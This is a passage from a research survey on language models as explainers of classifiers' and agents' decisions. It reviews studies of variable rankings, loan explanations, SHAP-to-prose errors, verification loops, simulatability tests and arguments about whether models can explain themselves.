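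Li and colleagues conclude that a model explains another model's activations better when its own are similar. On this task, "privileged access" therefore seems to mean mainly that a model can read vectors in a format close to its own. A related model shares this advantage, and a different one can acquire part of it through training.

That interpretation does not cover the task with hints, where the explainer receives ordinary text. Qwen may do better there because a fine-tuned copy of Qwen can still work out how Qwen would answer without the hint, while Llama has to predict another model's answers. The copy could therefore succeed without observing how the original reached its answer. Comparing the copy with other explainers that match the original's answers equally often would help show whether its advantage comes from answering similarly or from observing the original's process.

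Even if similarity explains the whole effect, it saves a lot of labelled data. With 0.8% of the training latents, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score for matching the reference labels, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

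## Explaining a classifier's or agent's individual decisions

When a bank's model refuses a loan application, the applicant wants to know what in the application counted against them, and the model's activations are of little use for that. A language model can help either as a translator, putting attributions computed by another method into prose, or as an autonomous explainer, inferring what drove the decision from only the inputs and outputs.

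In the earlier toy spam filter example, 2% of the message's words are "free" and none are "george". A translator would receive the SHAP values, +3 for each of these two words, and might write "The filter rejected this message because it often uses 'free' and never mentions George." An autonomous explainer would receive the message and the verdict, perhaps with verdicts on similar messages, and would have to discover the role of "george" by itself. A translator can misstate the attributions or repeat misleading ones, while an autonomous explainer can make up the whole explanation.

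### Ranking variables from altered copies of an input

Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Explainers*, tested whether GPT-4 could itself explain a classifier's decisions. As LIME does, they made many slightly altered copies of an input and recorded the classifier's output for each. They then put the results into a prompt and asked GPT-4 which input variables mattered most, whereas LIME would fit a linear model to the results.

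One of their examples has six variables, which the prompt calls only A to F. It prints three of the altered copies:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.192 | 0.240 | 0.118 | 1.007 | 0.091 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.298 | 0.256 | 0.128 | 1.091 | −0.261 | 0.168 | 0 |
| 0.526 | −0.298 | −0.123 | 1.078 | −0.141 | −0.110 | 1 |

The reply in the example is B, A, C, F, D, E, a ranking that a reader can roughly reproduce by hand. B averages 0.25 in the two copies with output 0 and is −0.30 in the copy with output 1, a gap of 0.55. The gaps for A, C and F are 0.28, 0.25 and 0.21, and those for D and E are below 0.06. The ranking follows the size of the gaps, except that it puts D before E. Three copies are far too few to separate influence from coincidence, so the prompts in the main experiments contained 16. Most of these prompts listed the changes from the original input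 instead of the new values, so GPT-4 did not have to subtract, and this led to better rankings.

Kroeger and colleagues compared three prompting strategies. The "ICL" in their names stands for in-context learning.

- Perturb ICL shows the altered copies and tells GPT-4 to think about the question before it answers.
- Perturb+Guide ICL shows the same copies and also prescribes a procedure. GPT-4 has to take the variables one at a time, rate each from 0 to 100 and insert it into a running ranking.
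- Explain ICL shows no altered copies. It gives GPT-4 some other inputs, the classifier's outputs and the rankings that an existing method such as LIME produced for them, then asks for the ranking of a new input.

With Explain ICL, GPT-4 imitates an explanation method and does not investigate the classifier at all.

#### Two ways to score a ranking

Some of the classifiers were logistic regressions, linear models whose coefficients can be read directly. For these, Kroeger and colleagues measured how many of the variables with the largest coefficients also ranked highest in the explanation. A stricter score, rank agreement, counts a variable only if it is in the right position. On a dataset about blood donors, the true order was A, C, B, D, and GPT-4 once answered A, B, C, D. Its top three variables are correct, but only A is in the right position, so the rank agreement is 1/3.

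A neural network has no such list of coefficients. The researchers instead added small random changes to the variables that an explanation ranked highest, left the others alone, and measured how far the predicted probability moved:

$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ the original input and $x'$ the changed one. PGI ("prediction gap on important" variables) should be large, and the same measure should be small when the changes affect only variables the explanation ranked low.

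The table gives rank agreement for the logistic regressions, summarised over the top one, two and three variables.

| Method | Blood donors | Reoffending | Credit default | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4, Perturb+Guide ICL | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| SHAP | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Random order | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

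GPT-4 learned something from the copies but did much worse than LIME and gradients. It came closer on neural networks, where changing the variables it ranked highest moved the prediction 90% to 98% as far as changing those that gradients ranked highest. But on the blood data, which has only four variables, changing randomly chosen variables moved the prediction 78% as far.

GPT-4's win over SHAP is weak evidence that its explanations are better. As the toy filter showed, the variable with the largest coefficient can still have a SHAP value of zero, so correct SHAP values will often disagree with the coefficients. The prediction gap also favours gradients, because it measures how the classifier responds to small changes, which is what a gradient describes.

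#### Where the rankings went wrong

On the reoffending data, Perturb ICL put the right variable first 1% of the time, compared with 13% for a random order. Kroeger and colleagues explain that several variables were almost equally important, so GPT-4 listed them alphabetically. Giving GPT-4 a procedure to follow raised the figure from 1% to 27%.

The wrong answer about blood donors had another cause. In the copies that GPT-4 received, B happened to fall whenever A rose, so B looked influential too. Any method can make this mistake with so few copies, and Kroeger and colleagues found LIME about as faithful as GPT-4 when LIME had only 16. LIME can avoid the mistake by using more copies, but GPT-4's rankings got worse with more, perhaps because it struggled with the longer prompts. In one reply about income, GPT-4 gave a ranking and then recommended SHAP, among other methods, as more accurate.

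Explain ICL closely matched the methods it imitated, with as few as four examples. For a logistic regression this may be easy, since gradients rank the variables in the same order for every input and GPT-4 could copy that order. Imitating an explanation method also doesn't require a language model. Fonseca (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, reports that models trained to imitate SHAP can come close to it with only two example explanations. ExplainerPFN itself, a model trained in advance on artificial tables, gets competitive results with no examples and no access to the classifier.

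Kroeger and colleagues also tested explanations of classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, using copies of reviews with some words deleted. On film reviews, removing the words that GPT-4 chose under Perturb ICL changed the predicted probability by 0.33, compared with 0.49 for LIME's words and 0.29 for random ones. Both GPT-4 and random choice beat all six gradient-based methods in this test.

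### Loan decisions without altered copies

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) came to a much less favourable conclusion about autonomous explainers in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*. They used 39,239 loans from the American lender LendingClub, each with 24 input variables such as annual income and credit score. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, to predict which borrowers would default. Their reference rankings of the variables used each coefficient multiplied by the borrower's value for the logistic regression, and SHAP for XGBoost.

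In the first test, GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash served as translators. The prompt listed the variables in order of importance, and the language model had to return them in the same order. Testing three language models on 500 loans and two predictive models produced 3,000 lists, of which 2,999 were perfect. In the remaining list, Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months".

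The models were prompted to copy the names exactly and not to explain anything, so their success at copying the list does not show that they can put attributions into prose without errors.

In the autonomous test, the language models received one borrower's values and predicted probability of default, and had to name the four variables that contributed most. Some prompts also gave the correct four variables for two example borrowers, those with the highest and lowest predicted risk. The table shows the average share of the four named variables that matched the reference.

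| | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Picking four of the 24 variables at random would give 4/24, or 17%. Without examples, no model did much better than that, and in the logistic-regression test Claude and Gemini did much worse.

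The two examples helped most with logistic regression. Geng and colleagues suggest that its attributions follow a similar pattern for all borrowers, while XGBoost's depend on how a particular borrower's variables combine. If so, the language models may have improved partly by copying the examples. One ranking printed in the study, apparently for the logistic regression, begins with the same four variables as one of the two examples, so repeating that example would have given a perfect score.

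Geng and colleagues also asked the models to rank all 24 variables. Gemini never produced a complete list. The other two models' top 20 overlapped with the reference by 82% to 95%, but a random choice of 20 variables would overlap by 83% (20/24) on average.

### Letters, names and evidence

Kroeger and colleagues and Geng and colleagues both used versions of GPT-4, so differences in model ability probably do not explain most of the gap between their results. The more obvious difference is the evidence in the prompt. Kroeger and colleagues provided sixteen altered copies, which show how the classifier reacts to changes. Geng and colleagues provided one borrower and one probability. Many different models could give that borrower the same probability for different reasons, so even a human expert could not identify the right variables from this evidence. The low scores on loans show that language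 models guess badly, but not that they are unable to learn from a classifier's behaviour.

The names of the variables probably matter too. Letters carry no meaning, so GPT-4 had to rank A to F from the copies. A name such as "Debt to Income Ratio" lets a model answer from what it knows about lending, and the loan prompt encouraged this by telling it to act as an expert credit risk analyst. Geng and colleagues think the models did rely on this general knowledge. If so, their answers describe what usually matters to lenders, which may not be what matters in this predictive model.

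General knowledge can also make an explainer look better than it is. If a classifier has learned the usual patterns, a model can name the right variables without looking at any evidence. Neither study tested every combination of letters or real names with and without altered copies. The most revealing condition would combine real names with altered copies that show the classifier behaving against common sense. A model that still gave the conventional answer would not be using the evidence. Geng and colleagues propose a related test for translators, in which the ranking in the prompt is shuffled to see whether the model follows or overrides it.

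Finally, the studies scored explanations against different references, so their scores are not directly comparable. For example, in the toy message with 2% "free" and no "george", the coefficients rank "george" above "free", 3 to 2. Multiplying each coefficient by the word's percentage in the message ranks "free" first, 4 to 0, and SHAP ranks the two words equally.

### Explaining an agent's choices

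An agent makes a series of decisions, and the effects of each one may appear only later. To say why an agent moved left, an explainer usually has to know what would have happened if it had moved right. Gross and Spieker tested this knowledge in their small artificial worlds. The exact answers came from model checking, in which software works through every state of a world and computes probabilities. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it gives

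$$Q(s,a) = \text{the highest chance of reaching the goal after taking } a \text{ in } s$$

assuming the best possible play afterwards. The best action is the one with the largest value. If moving right gives a 60% chance and moving down gives 30%, an explanation that calls down the better move is wrong, however well it reads.

The questions required a model to name the best and worst actions, rank all the actions, estimate the chance of success, spot dead ends, say which of two states was safer, and decide whether every successful route passes through a given state. The researchers chose up to 20 cases for each kind of question in each world, favouring difficult ones such as states where only one of many actions is best.

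| Answers from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, a reasoning model | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% |
| Random choice | 51% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 43% |

When the researchers picked cases at random instead, the smallest model scored 55%, about the same as chance. Qwen3.5's results also varied widely between worlds. It scored 99% on the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, but 59% on scheduling jobs of uncertain length, where random answers scored 53%. The river puzzle is well known, so memory may have helped.

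Passing is necessary because an explanation such as "The agent moved left because moving down risks falling into a hole" includes a claim about the world, which a model that misjudges the risk will get wrong. But passing is not sufficient. Suppose the agent has only learned to move left whenever there is a wall above it, and left also happens to be the best move in this state. A model with a perfect score might correctly judge that moving down is risky but wrongly conclude that the agent moved left to avoid the hole.

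The questions also concern the best possible play, while a real agent may play badly. Gross and Spieker point out that model checking can compute exact answers for a particular agent's policy in the same way. Those answers would show where the agent's choices lead, but not why it made them.

An explainer can fail even when it has the agent's actual decision procedure. Some robots choose actions using a behaviour tree, a readable program from which the true cause of a decision can be worked out. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) reports a test in which two language models had all the necessary information in the prompt. Both models, including the larger one, rarely found the true cause. They could not consistently connect causes with effects, which is especially important when cause and effect are far apart in time. Newer models may well do better.

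Another approach is to train the explainer. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write explanations that reflect how an agent decides. The model sees the situation but not the agent's decision, so it can't just restate the decision.

### Prose that contradicts the attributions

Translating a given explanation into prose seems easier, since the right answer is in the prompt. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used a more realistic test than copying a list. They trained classifiers on four datasets about credit, employment and education, and took 100 unfavourable decisions from each. Five language models received the person's data and the three largest SHAP values, and wrote an explanation addressed to that person.

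The researchers checked whether each explanation gave the right value for each variable, the right direction for its effect (for or against the person) and the right order of importance.

| Language model | Values correct | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
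| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the errors about direction, the language model presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call statements that sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values "plausible falsehoods". For example, in one dataset, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini said the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, arguing that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". The model relied on general knowledge instead of evidence about the classifier, as may have happened with the loans, but here it had been given the correct answer.

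With GPT-4o mini, these errors affected women more than men, because more women in this dataset had one to five years of experience. The model gave the right direction for the most important variable to 70% of men but only 37% of women. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant difference in accuracy between men and women.

Language models also invented reasons for a decision when none of the attributions supported it. The classifier for students assigned anyone whose predicted risk of failure was at least about 10% to remedial classes, so a student could be selected even though the main factors were favourable. In a third of the student cases, all three SHAP values pointed towards passing. Mistral Large and Ministral described some of these strengths as risks, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". The prompt also gave the predicted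 risk and the threshold, so the models could have accurately explained that the student's risk was above the low threshold despite these strengths.

Some models cited information that the classifier had never used. According to the prompt, a student's health played no part in the prediction, but some of GPT-4o mini's explanations to students in poor health included health as a factor that could affect their performance. Removing health from the prompt almost entirely stopped this error. That change would not have prevented the mistakes about work experience, which came from a variable that the explanation had to mention.

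#### Accurate translations of misleading numbers

A translator can also do its job perfectly and still mislead the reader, if the attributions are poor. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2024), in *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG*, built a system that answers questions about an image classifier. In their example, the classifier labels a street scene "parking lot" with a probability of 52%. The system removes one kind of object at a time, records the new probability $p$ and computes

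$$\text{importance} = \frac{p_{max} - p}{p_{max} - p_{min}}$$

where $p_{max}$ and $p_{min}$ are the highest and lowest probabilities after any removal. It then converts the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Removed from the image | Probability of "parking lot" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 17% | 10 |
| Traffic symbols | 52% | 4 |
| Driveways | 76% | 0 |

Removing the driveways raises the label's probability by 24 percentage points, so they are strong evidence against the label, but their importance score is 0. Removing the traffic symbols does not change the probability, yet their score is 4. An accurate translation of these scores would imply that the driveways did not matter. The language model also receives the probabilities, so it could in principle detect the mismatch.

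### Catching errors in the prose

One safeguard is to have a second model check each explanation before the user sees it. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o for both roles. A "Narrator" turns SHAP values into prose in the style of a few examples the user wrote, and a "Grader" scores the result for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. If the score is too low, the system can show the usual graph instead of the text.

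To test how well the Grader judged accuracy, the researchers prepared 50 explanations, 16 of which contained deliberate errors. At first the Grader regularly missed cases where the numbers were right but the direction was wrong, a kind of error that later turned out to be common in smaller translators. Its grading improved after the researchers added a specific instruction about this error and had it reason step by step.

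Some errors are subtler than a wrong number or direction. In Explingo's house-price example, a second floor of 983 square feet has a SHAP value of $16,217. The Narrator writes that "the presence of a second floor" of this size adds about $16,200 to the price. The figure is right, but SHAP compares the house with an average over the data, not with the same house without a second floor. A reader might wrongly conclude that removing the floor would lower the predicted price by that amount.

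He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, left less of the checking to a language model. Their system works in a loop:

1. A language model reads the explanation and extracts the order, direction and value that it gives for each variable.
2. Ordinary code compares these with the SHAP table and lists the errors.
3. The writing model receives the list and revises its text. The loop ends when the code finds no more errors or the system reaches a maximum number of rounds.

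In one example, the first draft gave a student's score for going out as 5 instead of 4, reversed the effect of weekend drinking and put two variables in the wrong order. The system caught all three mistakes. The best combination of model and design used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reduced the number of unfaithful explanations by 90% in three rounds.

Errors in the first step, extraction, are apparently rare. Van den Bulck and colleagues used the same kind of extraction, and when they checked 100 explanations by hand, 94 had been processed without error. A greater limitation is that the code compares only order, direction and value, so an explanation that gets all three right will pass even if it adds a false account of why experience matters to the classifier.

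### Answers from templates

TalkToModel avoids most of these errors because its language model never writes the answers. Slack, Krishna and colleagues designed it for classifiers that use tables of data (*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, 2022). The language model translates a user's question into a command in a small formal language. A program runs the command, and a template turns the result into a sentence.

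For example, a user can ask what a diabetes classifier predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index were 10 points higher. The system runs the classifier for both cases and answers that the share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. When asked which variables are important, it tries several attribution methods and normally uses the one whose top variables change the prediction most when altered.

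The language model can still mistranslate the question, and the user then gets a correct answer to a different one. The best model translated 64% to 77% of test questions exactly as intended, depending on the dataset. The templates repeat the conditions, as in "On data with age greater than 30", so a user can notice if the system has selected the wrong patients.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard that offers similar analyses. Each participant used each tool to answer five questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular prediction.

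| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, 45 healthcare workers | 75% | 86% |
| Of those, correct | 66% | 92% |
| Questions answered, 13 machine-learning specialists | 74% | 94% |
| Of those, correct | 63% | 100% |

The median time per question fell from 159 seconds to 76. Much of the improvement came from making information easier to find. Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about which variables mattered most for a single prediction. To answer them, users had to open the right tab, select the right case and sort the variables. The study therefore measured how well people could retrieve facts about a classifier, not whether those facts led to better decisions about patients.

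Among the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future, compared with 54% of the specialists. One specialist said they would "almost always rather look at the data" than get an answer within seconds.

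## Whether text that predicts behaviour explains it

Most of the methods described so far depend on the same argument:

1. The text lets a reader predict how a system will behave on new inputs.
2. Text can do this only by stating what the system relies on.
3. Therefore the text explains the system.

Held-out tests mostly address the first premise. Researchers check the second much less often, and a simple example shows that it can fail.

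### A filter that reacts only to links

Suppose a spam filter rejects every message with a link and accepts all others. In the mail it receives, 95% of the messages with links also contain an offer. An explainer model concludes, "The filter rejects offers." The numbers for 1,000 messages might be:

| | Offer | No offer |
|---|---|---|
| Link (rejected) | 190 | 10 |
| No link (accepted) | 10 | 790 |

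The description correctly predicts 980 of the 1,000 verdicts, although offers play no part in any of them.

Testing on held-out messages from the same source would also give about 98%, because links and offers occur together there too. Among the 20 messages predicted wrongly, the filter rejected exactly those with links, which is a clue to how it works. But a researcher who sees a score of 98% has little reason to read those messages.

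Editing the messages is a quick way to test the description. If someone deletes the offer but leaves the link in each of the 190 messages that contain both, the filter still rejects all of them, so the description is wrong every time. However, these edits don't show how the filter recognises a link. It might look for the letters "http", and a link written without them would then get through.

Suppose the filter is a neural network with one unit that tracks links and another that tracks offers, and only the first affects the verdict. Both units would have accurate descriptions. An intervention would distinguish them, as in the causal tests on the units of language models, because switching off the second would not change the verdict.

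Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a general result about such failures. Suppose a simplified explanation makes at most $\varepsilon$ more errors than the truth on ordinary data, but at least $\delta$ more in some region. If a share $\lambda$ of new data comes from that region and the rest is ordinary, then

$$\text{excess error} \ge \lambda\delta - \varepsilon$$

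For the filter, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, and $\delta$ is 1 for messages that have a link or an offer but not both. If half of the new mail is of this kind, the description will be wrong at least 48% of the time. Spammers could cause this shift just by leaving out the offers.

The second premise is easier to defend in a narrower form. A text probably states what a system's behaviour depends on if it still predicts that behaviour when links appear without offers, when offers appear without links, and when other likely causes are separated in the same way. Brain researchers do this by playing new stories to people in a scanner. Confounding in datasets is the same problem, but there is no system to experiment on. In either case, the conclusion may be wrong if nobody thought to separate out the true cause.

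### Predicting with and without the text

Anyone familiar with spam could predict many of a spam filter's decisions without an explanation, so a reader's accuracy with one means little unless we know how accurate the same reader is without it.

Researchers usually study this question with models that explain their own answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured counterfactual simulatability, or whether an explanation lets people predict a model's answers to altered questions. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim "because all aquatic animals swim". A reader will expect it to answer that starfish swim too, and if it doesn't, the explanation was misleading.

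Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions for each explanation. Human readers then decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied. Precision is the share of these implied answers that the model gave. Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions. In one case, GPT-4 said a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but it also said pork belly would not be hard to find. Precision had almost no correlation (0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations.

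As a check, Chen and colleagues made each model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the readers' predictions depended on the text. But the study had no condition without an explanation, so these figures don't show how much a normal explanation helps readers predict.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes that comparison. Its readers were five language models, which always saw the original question and answer. The altered questions came from real records, such as those of two heart patients who differ in at most two respects. The study expresses the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain, as Denamganaï did for NLA explanations. That share ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models.

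Much of this gain did not depend on which model wrote the explanation. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the average gain ranged from 28% to 33% across families, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. A sensible account of what usually matters for heart disease apparently helps a reader predict the answers of almost any capable model. Only the remaining difference, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, is evidence of something specific to the model being explained.

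The average also hides serious failures. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

#### What a random sentence adds

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one encyclopedia passage. GPT-5 mini received a model's answer to the first question and predicted that model's answer to the second. The table shows how much different texts improved GPT-5 mini's predictions of Llama 3 8B's answers.

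| Text given to the reader | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 24.0 |
| The sentence that an attribution method ranked highest | 16.9 |
| A random sentence | 4.5 |
| Llama's explanation after it answered | 3.2 |
| The highest-ranked evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 |

A random sentence from the passage helped slightly more than Llama's own after-the-fact explanation, probably because the reader never saw the passage and any sentence from it could supply useful facts. The highest-ranked sentence helped much more than a random one, which suggests the attributions contained real information. But some of that advantage may arise because two questions about the same passage often concern the same facts.

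Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of two other models' behaviour, by 18.2 points on average, so most of its value came from information about the passage and the task. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the reader, the gain from the highest-ranked sentence dropped from 16.9 points to 3.9, but Llama's reasoning still added 17.9.

### Human readers gain confidence more than accuracy

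Results from language-model readers may not apply to people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy could be chance, and it is too small to justify the extra confidence.

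Language-model readers in the same project gained far more, about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker. Some of the gain may have come from the models guessing more often instead of declining. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

Earlier, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But they asked what an explanation logically implies, whereas Hong and Roth asked people to guess what the model would do. A language model may be a good substitute for human readers in judging what an explanation implies, but a poor one in guessing what a model will do.

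Outside experiments, people often want to know whether a model's answer is right and have little interest in predicting the model's behaviour. Sun describes a fact-checking study in which participants saw a model's verdict, sometimes with an explanation, and could open two passages of evidence. Most participants (64%) opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. Those who reported relying more on the AI also made more use of its explanations.

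### Several explanations that fit

Li's main concern is that many explanations can fit the same data. The study illustrates this with 10,000 simulated credit scores, computed from a simple formula:

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation

Li trained five models of several kinds on these scores, all with low error, and computed SHAP values for each. In the true formula, utilisation matters slightly more than delinquencies (25 to 24), but the SHAP values for two of the models gave the reverse order. An analyst who had only one of the five models could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the formula.

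Li uses the term "Rashomon set" for a collection of explanations that perform about equally well, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In Li's proposed system, one language-model agent writes explanations, a second uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions when the explanations and predictions are inconsistent. The system then combines the explanations. It predicted customer departures, patient survival and clicks on live streams more accurately than the methods Li compared it with.

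"Faithful" here means true to the data, so this result doesn't show that one trained model has many equally good explanations. The SHAP values may be correct for each of the five models, which learned slightly different things. Someone explaining the credit data should therefore compare several models, but explaining a bank's refusal requires the model the bank used.

Even a single prediction can have more than one correct explanation, because people ask different questions about it. In the message that the earlier toy filter rejected, "free" and the missing "george" had equal SHAP values. But deleting every "free" would leave a score of 1, which the filter would still reject, while mentioning George often enough would get the message through. So it is correct to say that both words counted against the message, and also that it needed to mention George.

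The explanations "the filter rejects offers" and "the filter rejects links" make conflicting predictions about edited messages, so at most one can be right. A request for "the" explanation should therefore specify the question, and an explainer that returns several answers should indicate which are compatible.

A claim that an explanation is "faithful" is likewise incomplete unless it names the test used. One study in Sun's thesis trained models to write reasoning that scored well on one measure of faithfulness, then checked five others. Improvements on one measure often failed to carry over to others, particularly among tests that alter the question or the reasoning.

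### Can a model explain its own output?

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that models' accounts of their own outputs are not explanations. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and produces more text, without inspecting its weights, its training data or the computation behind the answer. If the model has no access to this information, its text can reflect it only by coincidence. Sarkar calls such accounts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

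Chatbots' explanations of their own answers can give users false confidence. New York lawyers submitted a brief with invented cases after asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and being told that it was. Sarkar proposes that chatbots state that they cannot explain their own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the answer. These arguments can still help users think critically. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula, for instance, usually needs to know how the formula works, not how the model produced it.

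The claim of impossibility is too strong, because attention heads give a model access to information it computed for earlier tokens in the same conversation. It could in principle use traces of how it reached an answer, but experiments are needed to show whether it does. Self-explanations had a small advantage in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which is consistent with some access to those traces, but a model might also predict itself well just by applying the same habits again.

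Sarkar's objection also has a limited scope. Sarkar accepts LIME as a real explanation, and LIME uses only a model's outputs on altered inputs. An explainer model that is given a classifier's outputs on altered messages has the same kind of evidence. It can still misinterpret that evidence, but its account is based on the classifier's behaviour.

### Credit for prediction, credit for explanation

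In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) makes a related argument about language models used to explain human decisions. Wang distinguishes between predicting what people choose, writing a plausible reason for the choice, and identifying what produced it. A model can do the first two by predicting the choice from general patterns and attaching a familiar psychological story, so good predictions and convincing reasons are not enough to show that it has identified what produced the choice.

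Wang leaves open the possibility that language models can explain decisions. Before crediting a model with an explanation, researchers should state exactly what is being explained, rule out simpler systems that would pass the same test, choose evidence that suits the claim, and limit the conclusion to the people and tasks they studied.

Suppose someone refuses a coin flip that would win $110 or lose $100, and a model's explanation is that they dislike losses. A dislike of risk in general would explain the refusal equally well. A better test is to offer the same person a choice between $100 for certain and a coin flip for $210 or nothing. Someone who minds only losses should take the flip, because neither outcome is a loss, while someone who dislikes risk may still refuse. The second choice supports the model's explanation only if that explanation predicts it and the alternative does not.

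The objection to Wang is that many users need only an accurate prediction with an understandable reason. Wang accepts that this is useful but objects to calling it a scientific explanation. The dispute is partly about the word "explanation", but it also has practical consequences. A company can use either account to forecast refusals, but to reduce them it needs to know whether to remove the losses or the risk.

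### Replacing the system instead of explaining it

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use transparent models instead. An explanation that matched a black box on every input could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the person affected by a decision usually can't tell whether their case is one of them.

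The spam filter example seems to strengthen this argument further. The statement "The filter rejects offers" leads to only 20 wrong predictions in 1,000, but it does not give a true reason for any of the 200 rejections. If the mail provider used the written rule "reject messages with links", users could read the actual reason instead of inferring it from successful predictions.

Such models suit lending. As Li notes, US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and simple models such as logistic regression remain competitive at credit scoring. But even with a completely transparent model, such as the toy filter with "free" and "george", people can still misunderstand which word mattered in a particular message.

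Replacing a black box with a transparent model is also not always possible. No short list of rules can do the work of a large language model, an outside auditor may have no power to replace a company's system, and a neuroscientist cannot replace the brain. Where replacement is possible, language models can help. Peng and colleagues suggest using SAEs to find the concepts a black box uses, then building a transparent model from the ones its designers consider acceptable.

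### Hypotheses that nobody thought to test

Peng and colleagues also make the best case for text that has not yet been shown to explain anything. They distinguish between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. SAEs have done poorly at acting on known concepts. In a study of 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly.

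An unreliable latent does less harm when it is used for discovery. Once researchers have got an idea for a concept from it, they can label the texts for that concept themselves and ignore the latent. If the idea was wrong, the labels will show it. In one project, SAEs helped researchers find that people whose ratings are used to train chatbots often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Few researchers would have thought to check for both of these preferences.

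On this view, "The filter rejects offers" is useful even though it is false. It gives a researcher a reason to delete the offers, and when the verdicts don't change, the links are an obvious next thing to test. This helps only if someone runs the test, and checking a long list of plausible suggestions can take more effort than it is worth.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important. For example, a bank that must show its model ignores applicants' sex already knows what to test.
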